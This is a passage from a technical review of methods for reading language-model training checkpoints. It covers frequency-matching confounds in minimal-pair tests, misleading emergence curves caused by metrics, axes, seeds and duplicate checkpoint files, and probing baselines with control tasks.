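*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets three times, with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The very rare words occur roughly once in every 6 million to 60 million words. Across seven finished base models with up to 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from common to very rare words, although the sentences became much less probable. Accuracy on agreement changed little, and most of the losses came in sets that depend on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive ("All fitters are lauded by most laymen"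 against "All fitters are toiled by most laymen").

This is good evidence that modern models don't need familiar words for agreement, but it doesn't apply to early checkpoints. By step 64, a Pythia model has trained on about 134 million tokens, so a word at the bottom of that range will have appeared about twice. If the model fails on such a word, it may only be because it hasn't learned that the word is a noun. Invented words have the same problem at any checkpoint, unless the prompt gives enough information to classify them.

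Rare words are also often split into several tokens, and the last token may be very common. A plural like "antagonists" could end in the token "s", and "s are" is a frequent bigram. Irregular plurals such as "men" help to check for this because they lack the "s" ending. In Warstadt and colleagues' agreement tests, GPT-2 and another transformer, Transformer-XL, scored less than 1.3 points lower on irregular nouns than on regular ones. The group still thought that further evidence, such as tests on invented words, was needed to establish that GPT-2 had an abstract concept of number.

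Another version of this test checks whether a model's judgements stay steady when only the words change. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used sentences from linguistics publications, with eight versions of each of 519 sentence types. Human ratings of the same type varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' ratings by 0.451 to 0.554. A trigram model's ratings varied by 0.331, closer to the human figure than any neural model's, so steady judgements alone are not a sign of grammatical knowledge.

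### Loss by position in the sequence

A 5-gram model's loss stops improving once it has four tokens of context. To find out whether a checkpoint has the same limit, one can average its loss at each token position over many sequences. If the loss keeps falling hundreds of tokens in, the checkpoint is using more context than an n-gram model with a small n can. Belrose and colleagues made measurements of this kind on Pythia-12B.

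A falling curve could mean that the model has worked out the topic or that it is copying earlier phrases from the context. Shuffling all but the last few tokens before each prediction would help to tell these apart, because it breaks up the phrases but keeps the topic words.

A flat curve is weak evidence as well. Predicting "are" after "The keys" takes only two words of context, so a model could have learned agreement and show no benefit from a longer passage. The benefit of context can also be small compared with that of word frequency. Chang and colleagues regressed the final surprisal of a million tokens on several features of the text. Token frequency accounted for 27% of the variance and 5-gram probability for another 32.5 percentage points, while context length added 0.7. Their sequences were only 128 tokens long, so this may understate what longer passages contribute.

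### Regressing out n-gram probability

The last test controls for frequency statistically. The regression in the previous section did this for ordinary words, and the same idea works for minimal pairs. For each item, let m be the log-probability the neural model gives the right verb minus the log-probability it gives the wrong one, and let g be the same difference for the n-gram model. The regression is

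m = a + b·g.

The slope b measures how strongly the model follows the counts, and a is the model's preference for the right verb when the counts are equal.

In the worked example, g is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for "The keys are" and ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 for "The keys to the cabinet are". Suppose a checkpoint has m = 1.5 on the short sentence and −0.2 on the long one. Then b = 1.7/3.4 = 0.5 and a = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.7. The checkpoint gets the long sentence wrong, but on an item with neutral counts it would give the right verb about twice the probability of the wrong one. Accuracy alone would not show this partial knowledge. A real test would need many items, with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects so that a general preference for "is" cancels out.

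The result depends on which counts the regression uses. If g comes from a bigram model, the remainder may still include trigram knowledge, and if it comes from a 5-gram model, the remainder may include associations between words further apart. The method can also be too strict. Grammatical sequences are more common than ungrammatical ones, so grammar and counts mostly agree, and the regression attributes much of their shared effect to the counts.

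### Comparing a model with simpler models over training

These tests can be repeated at every checkpoint to see when a model stops resembling a simpler one. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues did this with small GPT-2 models in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021). At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's accuracies on all 67 BLiMP sets with those of several reference models. These included n-gram models and two neural models that ignore word order, one given all the preceding words (a "bag of words") and the other given only the last five.

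The small GPT-2 correlated strongly with the unigram model at first, but only briefly. Early on, the two models that ignore word order resembled the network more closely than the n-gram models did, which suggests that the identity of the preceding words mattered more than their order. Later the n-gram models matched it better, especially the bigram model, but then their resemblance declined too. By then the bag-of-words model matched the network much more closely than the five-word model did, so the network was probably using context from further back.

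The comparison also explains some strange scores. The unigram model scores 100% on seven sets, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. This can happen when the two sentences in every pair differ in the same way, so the more common word is always right or always wrong. The small GPT-2 was already doing well on six of the eight sets that the unigram model solves. On three of the sets where the unigram model scores 0%, the GPT-2 also started at 0% and then improved.

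Some skills seemed to appear early and then disappear. A model can get every item right in one such test set by always choosing "she" over "herself", and in another by always choosing "not ever" over "probably ever". Choshen and colleagues argue that, early in training, the network solved these sets as an n-gram model would. The 2023 baselines support this, since the 5-gram model trained on child speech scores 100% on both sets. This explains the early success but not why the model does worse later.

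However, the small GPT-2 also succeeded from the start on four of the eight sets that the unigram model gets completely wrong. Early checkpoints therefore do more than match word frequencies when they compare two sentences, even when they mostly generate "the". Choshen and colleagues suggest that frequency may decide which word is most probable overall, while the choice between two nearly identical sentences depends more on context. That context could still be a single preceding word. The list correlations can't settle this, because they compare only accuracies.

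### Sorting the early behaviours

With these tests, the behaviours that researchers have reported from early checkpoints fall out roughly as follows:

| Early behaviour | What the tests show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating common words and phrases | Nearly the same output whatever the prompt | Frequency matching |
| Early drops in the loss on single words | Word frequency predicts most of the timing | Mostly frequency matching |
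| Agreement with an adjacent word | Bigram counts are enough | Frequency matching is enough to explain it |
| Sensitivity to the topic | Remains after controls for unigrams and 5-grams | Not settled |
| Copying from the context | Needs text in which training counts give no help | Not settled for ordinary text |
| Right answers where unigram counts point the wrong way | Not frequency matching of single words | Not settled for longer n-grams |

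Repeated phrases are the clearest case, because a model can produce them from bigram frequencies without copying. At step 1,000, 71.1% of the completions that Chang and colleagues collected contained "of the first" at least twice. A bigram model can fall into the same loop if "the" is its most likely word after "of", "first" after "the" and "of" after "first". The sampling temperature of 0.3 exaggerated the effect. This temperature raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 before rescaling, so a word twice as probable as another became about ten times as likely to appear. Repetition also continued after the n-gram regime, with 10.8% of completions repeating a three-word phrase at least three times at step 10,000 and 4.7% at step 1 million.

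Loss curves for individual words can look like learning when very little has happened. Chang and colleagues date a word's acquisition to the point where its surprisal has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Token frequency alone accounts for 76% of the variance in these dates. Among a million examples, 122 had some of the lowest 5-gram probabilities and some of the earliest dates. Of these, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%, so a very small drop in surprisal was enough to give them an early date.

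Topic sensitivity is harder to classify. In Michaelov and colleagues' regressions, words similar in meaning to the context received higher probability after the first 10 to 100 steps, even with controls for unigram and 5-gram probability, so short n-grams don't explain the effect. But the model may have learned only that certain words tend to occur in the same passage, which is a longer-range frequency statistic. A direct test would change only the context. The same paper describes such an experiment on BERT, in which putting "airplane" in front of "I want to become a" raised the probability of "pilot". Running it on early checkpoints with a range of related and unrelated words would at least show whether the context causes the effect.

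One way to test for copying is to give the model a random string of tokens followed by the same string again. Counts from the training text don't help predict the second copy, so a model that predicts it well must be using the context. In ordinary text, a repeated phrase is often also a common one, which makes copying hard to distinguish from frequency matching. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanisms for copying form only after a model has learned n-grams from its training data. If that holds generally, apparent copying at the first checkpoints is more likely to be a frequency effect.

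### Frequency matching late in training

The problem persists at later checkpoints. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested all eight sizes of Pythia on twelve tasks at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. On five tasks, accuracy fell as training went on, and it fell faster in larger models. On three more, accuracy may also have fallen, but only in the largest one or two models. When more training or a bigger model makes results worse, it is called inverse scaling.

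Memo Trap, one of the five, directly tests for frequency matching. The prompt asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but "fonder" is the usual ending, and a 5-gram model trained on enough text would choose it. The longer a Pythia model trains, the more often it completes the familiar saying. An early checkpoint that scores higher than a later one is probably not better at following instructions, and may just not have learned the saying yet.

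The other declines are not all due to frequency. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to end a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly, and the wrong answer comes from the pattern in the prompt, not from the training text. TruthfulQA, which contributed two of the five tasks, uses common misconceptions as wrong answers, so frequency is a plausible explanation but not the only one. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, and they had one run per size, so the results don't show how common such declines are.

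*Inverse Scaling* (2023) later followed a family of Anthropic models through training and found more complicated trends. Performance on some tasks got steadily worse, while on many others it first improved and then got worse, especially in the larger models. On one task the trend reversed several times during one run, and on another the paper suggests that unequal numbers of each answer made small changes look large. Performance on Memo Trap still improved with training in the smaller models, which may mean that they never learned the sayings well enough to be misled by them.

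The failures can also be reversible. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovers in sufficiently large models on six of eleven inverse-scaling tasks. A single worked example in the prompt turned every declining trend into a flat or U-shaped one. These results concern model size, not training time, but they are a reason not to assume that a model lacks a capability because it gives the frequent answer by default. It may have the capability and need a clearer prompt to use it.

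### The objection that frequency is part of competence

One could object that the distinction between frequency matching and capability is artificial, because knowing how often words occur and which words go together is part of speaking a language. Part of knowing English, for example, is knowing that "strong tea" is more usual than "powerful tea". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, who criticise these benchmarks, partly agree. They say that vocabulary, irregular forms and the kinds of object each verb takes have to be learned by rote, from experience.

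The objection is correct in such cases. A speaker has to have learned something about "boast" to know that "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is wrong, and the losses that White and Arase found on very rare words are largely of this kind. Removing all frequency information from these items would also remove the knowledge being tested.

Subject-verb agreement applies even to nouns that a speaker has never heard before. A bigram model that has learned "keys are" will still get "The keys to the cabinet are" wrong. So whether frequency matching counts as a capability depends on the claim. It is fair evidence that a checkpoint has learned common word combinations, but poor evidence that it has learned a rule. Imperfect performance doesn't rule out a rule, because people also miss more agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

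Researchers also disagree about whether minimal pairs can show grammatical knowledge at all. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, summarise two opposing arguments. One is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so letting models choose between two makes the test too easy. The other is that a sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning, and comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning is a good way to cancel that out. Bazin and colleagues take no side, but their comparison of small models gives some reason for caution. The best model trained on 100 million words scores 86% on BLiMP, but on a benchmark that tests whether models generalise by surface features or by syntax, most entries in the same line of research follow surface features.

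Researchers who use small models to study how children learn language have argued that a success is more informative than a failure, because one success proves that learning from the data is possible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this holds only if the test has no shortcuts. N-gram statistics dominate a model's predictions at early checkpoints, so success there on items that a 5-gram model also solves does not establish that the model has learned a rule.

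## Why emergence curves can mislead about when a capability appears

An emergence curve plots a skill or an internal measure against training progress, and researchers use it to estimate when something appears. Frequency matching can make that estimate wrong. The estimate also depends on the test items, how the test turns probabilities into a score, which checkpoints exist, and which training run they come from.

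### The mix of test items

The share of test items on which the frequent answer is right shapes the whole emergence curve.

Suppose that an early checkpoint always picks the more frequent answer. It scores 100% on the items where that answer is right and 0% on the others. A later checkpoint scores 90% on the first group and 60% on the second. These are invented numbers, but they describe a model that has begun to learn the skill and now overrides frequency more often, sometimes wrongly. The total score depends on the mix:

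| Share of items where the frequent answer is right | Early total | Later total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 87% | −3 |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| 20% | 20% | 66% | +46 |

If s is the share of items where the frequent answer is right, overall accuracy changes by 60 − 70s points between the two checkpoints. When s is above 6/7, or about 86%, accuracy falls even though the model is learning. Dating the skill to the point where accuracy passes 70% would suggest that the model had it from the start if s is 80%, acquired it between the two checkpoints if s is 50%, and still lacks it if s is 20%.

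Splitting the items by which answer is frequent, as in the previous section, gives two separate curves that don't depend on the mix.

In the Pythia runs with ten seeds, van der Wal and colleagues found that models start to learn the gender agreement items in BLiMP between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, on a separate test of bias, the models shift suddenly to a strong preference for male words. A gender agreement item might compare "Mary hurt herself" with "Mary hurt himself". A model that always prefers "himself" gets only the items with male names right, so its accuracy equals the share of male names in the set. Separate curves for male and female names would show whether the early rise reflects learned agreement or the same shift in preference.

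### Sentence length and falling loss

Some biases also grow or shrink during training, so a model can score better on a fixed set of items without learning the rule being tested. For example, a test that compares the total probabilities of two sentences penalizes the one with more tokens, because each extra token lowers the sentence's log probability by the loss on that token. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the average loss per token falls from 7.4 nats at step 256 to 5.4 at step 1,000 and 4.7 at step 2,000, so the penalty for an extra token of average difficulty shrinks by 2.7 nats.

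Suppose the grammatical sentence in a pair is one token longer, and the other words favour it by a steady 5 nats. The penalty for the extra token shrinks during training, so the sentence loses the comparison by 2.4 nats at step 256 and by 0.4 at step 1,000, then wins by 0.3 at step 2,000. If every pair in the set comes from the same template, accuracy can jump from near 0% to near 100% even though the preference the test is meant to measure hasn't changed. When the grammatical sentence is the shorter one, the model is right from the start, again because of length.

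Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty on longer sentences, but it can favour them instead, because an extra token that is easy to predict raises the average. A compromise is to divide by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1. The right power may differ between checkpoints, so using pairs of equal length, or comparing only the words that differ, is safer when studying training over time.

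### All-or-nothing scores

The way a test scores an answer can make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose that a task requires an exact answer of ten tokens, and that a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
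| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% raises the exact-match score by less than 3 points, while the same 20-point gain from 70% to 90% raises it by 32. A small test flattens the early part of the curve further. On a 200-question test, a model with 50% per-token accuracy would get 0.2 answers right on average and would score zero about 82% of the time.

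Researchers have reported that some abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the abruptness often comes from the metric. On arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 family's exact-match scores jumped with model size, but a score that counted the wrong tokens in each answer improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing suitable metrics. Their evidence concerns model size, but exact-match scores can hide gradual improvement during training in the same way.

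Two-way choices are scored with a threshold. A minimal pair counts as right once the model's preference for the grammatical sentence (the difference in log-probability) rises above zero. Suppose the average preference over a set of items climbs steadily from −1 to +1, with individual items normally distributed around it. If the items are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy rises from 2% to 98%. If they are varied, with a standard deviation of 2, the same progress raises accuracy only from 31% to 69%. Test sets built from templates contain many similar items, so they are especially likely to produce sudden jumps.

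### Objections to the metric argument

Exact match shows when a model becomes useful for a task like addition, where a sum with one wrong digit is a wrong answer, while a graded score may show when the model started to improve. For someone who wants to use the model, the jump in exact answers is real, and a smoother metric doesn't make it less important.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models performed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even when measured with continuous metrics. If so, the choice of metric can't fully explain emergence on those tasks.

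Graded scores can also mislead at early checkpoints because they give credit for frequency matching. Suppose that three tokens in a ten-token answer are commas, full stops or very common words that follow from the previous token. A model that knows only bigrams could get 30% of the tokens right without getting any full answer right. The graded curve would start to rise while the model was still learning n-gram statistics, long before it could do the task. So a graded score can date a capability too early, whereas an exact-match score tends to date it too late. It helps to score an n-gram model with the same graded metric and find where the neural model starts to outperform it.

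### Changes that an average hides

Metrics can also make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 6 nats to 1 within a few hundred steps. This lowers the average loss by only 0.025 nats. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model's loss falls by 0.7 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a breakthrough in that period would account for less than 4% of the drop and be too small to notice on the learning curve.

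Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such changes are common. They break the change in loss into parts that correspond to different directions in weight space, then group examples whose loss changes similarly. On synthetic arithmetic and natural language, they found groups that correspond to recognisable skills.

A more recent experiment, *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), shows how much two models with the same average loss can differ. It compared four models with 254 million parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Three of them had first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data. The experiment measured perplexity (e raised to the average loss) and accuracy on 17 tasks such as string operations, word forms and reading comprehension.

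| First trained on | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models have the same perplexity but differ by 7 points in accuracy. Du and colleagues had reported that models with the same loss perform alike even if they differ in size and amount of data. The two results may be compatible, since the models in the 2026 experiment had unusual and different starts, but perplexity alone was not enough to predict what these models could do. On BLiMP, all four models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then barely improved, while their accuracy on the 17 tasks kept rising. Someone who saw only the BLiMP curve might think that learning was complete after a quarter of the run.

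The choice of tasks also affects these curves. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of the three models with symbolic training reached 80% on it. This rule excludes tasks that no model learned and tasks that only the ordinary model learned. It makes sense for studying how skills emerge, but the average curve over the remaining tasks will tend to rise, and the rule slightly favours the method under test.

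They also report that the model trained on logic reached 80% mean accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens than the ordinary model. The ordinary model ends at 77.3%, so if both figures refer to the same average, the ordinary model must have passed 80% and later fallen back. Because scores can fall back like this, it is risky to date a skill by the first time a noisy curve crosses a threshold. A model with more saved checkpoints also has more chances to cross the threshold by luck, so it may seem to learn earlier than one with fewer. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints reduces this effect.

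### Checkpoint spacing and the horizontal axis

Pythia's saved steps double up to 512 and then fall on multiples of 1,000. Plots of training often use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling has the same width, because otherwise all the early checkpoints would sit on top of one another. The two kinds of axis give very different impressions of how long a change took:

| Steps | Share of training | Share of a logarithmic axis from step 1 | Checkpoints in between |
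|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 512 | 0.36% | 53% | 8 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.34% | 6% | 0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6.3% | 19% | 8 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 93% | 22% | 132 |

In a 143,000-step run, a rise between steps 1,000 and 5,000 takes up 2.8% of a linear axis, where it looks almost vertical, and 14% of a logarithmic axis, where it looks like a slope. The effect reverses late in training. A change between steps 100,000 and 143,000 takes up 30% of the linear axis but only 3% of the logarithmic one, where it looks sudden. Looking abrupt on only one of the two axes is not enough to show that a change was abrupt.

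The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 is a problem on either axis. The model trains on about a billion tokens in those 488 steps, while its loss is still falling quickly. If it fails a test at step 512 and passes at step 1,000, it could have learned the skill gradually over the whole interval or all at once at, say, step 600. The plot shows a straight line between the two points in either case. It is accurate to say that the skill appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, but papers often give only the later step.

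Researchers widen the gaps further when they test only some of the checkpoints. To save computing time, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks at Pythia's early checkpoints up to step 1,000, then at step 3,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. They describe one phase of learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and another between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but they ran no benchmarks between steps 3,000 and 13,000, the range that contains the boundary.

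A clearer example comes from BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with intermediate checkpoints. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured how similarly a model represents different languages. One measure is the share of tokens whose internal activations look more like those of another language than their own. In the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, this share rises from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A second measure, based on which tokens lie near one another, jumps over the same interval. The paper describes this as an abrupt phase transition, but there is no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change might have taken all 90,000 steps.

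The same paper also gives a reason to be wary of the first measure, which uses only the directions in which the activations vary most. Two directions covered 98% of the variance in every model that scored high, while every model that scored low needed at least 20. The measure may therefore jump when the activations collapse onto a few directions, even if the languages remain distinguishable in the others. The second measure uses all directions, so it is better evidence that something changed, though it can't narrow down when.

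Another model in that study, SmolLM3, already scores 0.81 on the first measure at its earliest checkpoint, step 40,000, so its checkpoints show only that the change happened before then.

### Differences between seeds

The point in training when a capability appears can also be specific to one run. In the ten-seed Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy follows similar curves across seeds, and that larger models do better. But on four of the eight tasks, models of every size stayed at chance, so any small rise in those curves is probably noise.

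To find unusual runs, the group looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for models of the same size, using the four tasks on which all models beat chance. Only the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, met this criterion. The group also summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size, then sorted the checkpoints into five states using a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into a few recurring states. The two unusual runs left one state too early and later returned to a previous one. They began to differ from the other runs long before their benchmark scores got worse.

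This can't yet serve as an early warning, because the group needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final performance reliably. Researchers with a single run of a large model usually can't tell from its early checkpoints whether it is typical.

The states also show that runs can agree on final scores but differ in timing. The 160-million-parameter runs all left the first state at step 2,000. The 14-million-parameter runs left it at step 5,000 on average, with a spread of 700 steps between seeds. The 410-million-parameter runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even without the two unusual runs. On this measure, the timing from a single run at that size would be almost useless.

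Seeds can also give the same answers before they have learned much. The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, pₑ is 25%, so κ = 0.7 means identical answers on about 78% of questions and κ = 0.5 on about 63%. Agreement between seeds peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settles at about 0.5. Over the same early period, the models agree much less with their own final answers. Van der Wal's group suspects that all the models start by choosing the same wrong answers. Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs were likewise most alike when they were closest to unigram statistics.

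### Divergence between seeds while the loss falls

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the seeds' full predictions instead of their chosen answers. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and computed the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities, at 4,662 positions in held-out text. The loss fell throughout training, but the difference between seeds did not:

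| Steps | Divergence between seeds | What the predictions resemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Even guessing |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Increasingly, unigram frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Decreasingly, unigram frequencies |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Predictions that use more of the context |

The runs diverge when they start to use context, because each does so somewhat differently. Between steps 256 and 2,000, a single run is therefore a poor guide to when a skill appears, and Pythia has only two checkpoints inside that range. The boundaries are approximate because the study used steps that roughly double each time.

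Runs of the smallest models with different seeds never reconverge, and end training about as far apart as they began. For rare tokens, the runs are further apart at the end than at the start. Runs also diverge more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "in". An emergence curve is thus more likely to vary between seeds if the test item depends on a rare noun than if it depends on common function words. The researchers repeated the analysis on BLiMP, comparing the probabilities that runs give to the two sentences in a pair, and found broadly the same pattern.

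These results seem to conflict with the kappa scores, which peak near step 1,000, when the predictions have already been diverging for some time. But two models can pick the same wrong option while giving it quite different probabilities. The benchmark study also had no measurements between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true peak could be later than step 1,000. Fehlauer and colleagues' sample includes seed 3, one of the two unusual runs at 410 million parameters, which may have affected the later part of the curve at that size.

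### Duplicate checkpoint files

Published files can be wrong too. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they downloaded were byte-identical to another checkpoint with a different step number:

| BLOOM model | Steps with identical files |
|---|---|
| 560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| 1.7B | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 1.7B | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| 3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| 7.1B | 100,000 and 200,000 |

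The group could not tell which label in each pair was correct, so they dropped both files. This left only four checkpoints for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from step 50,000 to step 200,000, and none from early training.

An emergence curve that included these duplicate files would show changes that never happened. If the shared 560M file really comes from step 500,000, the curve would show a model that had learned nearly everything by step 10,000 and lost some of it by step 100,000. If it comes from step 10,000, the curve would show a collapse at step 500,000 and a full recovery at step 600,000. The identical files at steps 1,000 and 10,000 would create a false plateau where early learning should be fastest. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had no duplicates, so duplicates don't explain its apparent jump.

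Comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, catches exact copies in minutes but misses unique files with the wrong label. To find those, one can compute the loss on a fixed text at every checkpoint and look for points that don't fit a smoothly falling curve. This works well early in training, when the loss changes a lot between checkpoints, and less well later, when neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same loss.

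### Evidence that a change is sudden

A sudden change is more credible when it appears in the same interval on several measures that could have given different results. Accuracy and loss on the same items are weak evidence together because both are computed from the same probabilities. It is stronger evidence if the change also appears in a continuous score for the same skill, on a second test set with different words and a different mix of items, and with other seeds. An internal measure can also help, but a probe may detect a property well before the model's behaviour depends on it.

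The evidence also needs to include enough checkpoints inside the interval. If a suite has none, researchers can sometimes resume training from the last checkpoint before the change and save the weights more often. The exact text Pythia was trained on at each step is public, so researchers could rerun the 488 steps after step 512 and save the weights every ten steps. To reproduce the original run, they would also need the optimiser's internal state, because the size of each update depends on previous updates. Without it, they would be starting a new run from the same weights.

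The changes in Pythia after step 1,000 are a good test of these standards. Accuracy on several benchmarks moves away from chance around then, in all five sizes and across seeds. In the other study, the divergence between seeds stops rising at about step 2,000, when the models also start to benefit more from earlier context, a sign that induction heads (components that copy repeated patterns) have formed. These measurements of different things point to a real change in how the models work between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

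But they may share a cause. Pythia's warmup ends at about step 1,430, so any measure sensitive to the size of the updates may change direction at that point. Van der Wal's group found that the model's internal representations change fastest near step 2,000, close to the end of the warmup, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warmup may have affected the phases they found. More seeds wouldn't settle this, because all of them use the same schedule. Belrose and colleagues addressed it for the n-gram curves by running a longer warmup, but no comparable check exists for the divergence between seeds, so the timing of that change could still be due to Pythia's training recipe.

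## Probes on early checkpoints

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. It doesn't use the model's output, which early in training mostly follows word frequencies. But a probe can score well just by recognising individual words, which is possible even in an untrained network.

### Training a probe at each checkpoint

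At every layer, a language model represents each token as a vector of activations, which has 1,024 numbers in the 410-million-parameter Pythia. To build a part-of-speech probe, researchers run the model on sentences that linguists have labelled and save the vector at each word. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the vector, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. A linear probe has the form

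p(label | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b),

where h is the vector, h̄ is the average vector in the training set, and W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. For a numerical property, the probe is a linear regression, ŷ = w·(h − h̄) + b₀. The researchers score the probe on new sentences, then train a fresh one at the next checkpoint. A rising curve therefore means that some linear rule can read the property more accurately than before, not that the model uses such a rule.

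In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar, Belkin and Warstadt trained probes for 12 properties at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000. They covered all 24 layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and all 16 layers of the 1-billion-parameter one. With three seeds and a matching control for every probe, they trained 54,720 probes in total.

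### Word identity and untrained networks

A probe that can tell words apart needs little more than a lookup table to label parts of speech, because "cabinet" is almost always a noun and "the" is always a determiner. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector, and every layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Random vectors with a thousand entries are rarely similar, so a linear classifier can tell the tokens apart before the first training step.

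*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that probes on two randomly initialised models clearly beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label, but did far worse than probes on the trained models. The probes on the random models relied mostly on word identity and hardly at all on word order.

Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a probe with the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, and reporting only the improvement. Checkpoint suites that include step 0 already contain such a network. Using this baseline can change the conclusion a lot. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight pretrained models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, the probes scored 0.718 to 0.739, but probes on random networks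 scored 0.676 to 0.690.

Information other than word identity can also survive random layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trained a probe to locate a signal injected into a model's activations. At step 0, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score could come from memorising words. For each word type v in the vocabulary, they draw a random label C(v) from the same set as the real labels, in similar proportions. The control label of the i-th word in a sentence is then

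yᵢ = C(xᵢ),

whatever the context. "Keys" might be an adverb and "cabinet" a preposition, in every sentence in which they occur. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

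| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network and the linear probe have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer beat the second on real tags by 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, by 31.4 to 26.0, probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a linear probe identifies the input token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily in the middle ones.

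*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a good control score need not come from the probe. If the activations encode which word is present, they also encode every label that depends only on the word, including a random one. The paper's own method reached 74.5% on random tags, making it the least selective method tested, even though other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is thus a reason to doubt that a score reflects more than word identity, but it doesn't prove that the score came from the probe rather than the activations.

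High selectivity doesn't replace the step-0 baseline either. For the other geometric property in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, selectivity against shuffled labels was 0.558 to 0.597, but pretraining had raised the score by only 0.174 to 0.220. Random networks therefore already scored roughly 0.5, where chance was 0.125.

### The twelve properties

Wang and colleagues chose properties of three kinds:

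| Kind | Properties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Log-probability of a token from unigram, bigram and trigram counts; bigram and trigram PMI | R², the share of variance explained |
| Syntax | Part of speech; a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on; the distance to that word; depth in the sentence's tree | Accuracy |
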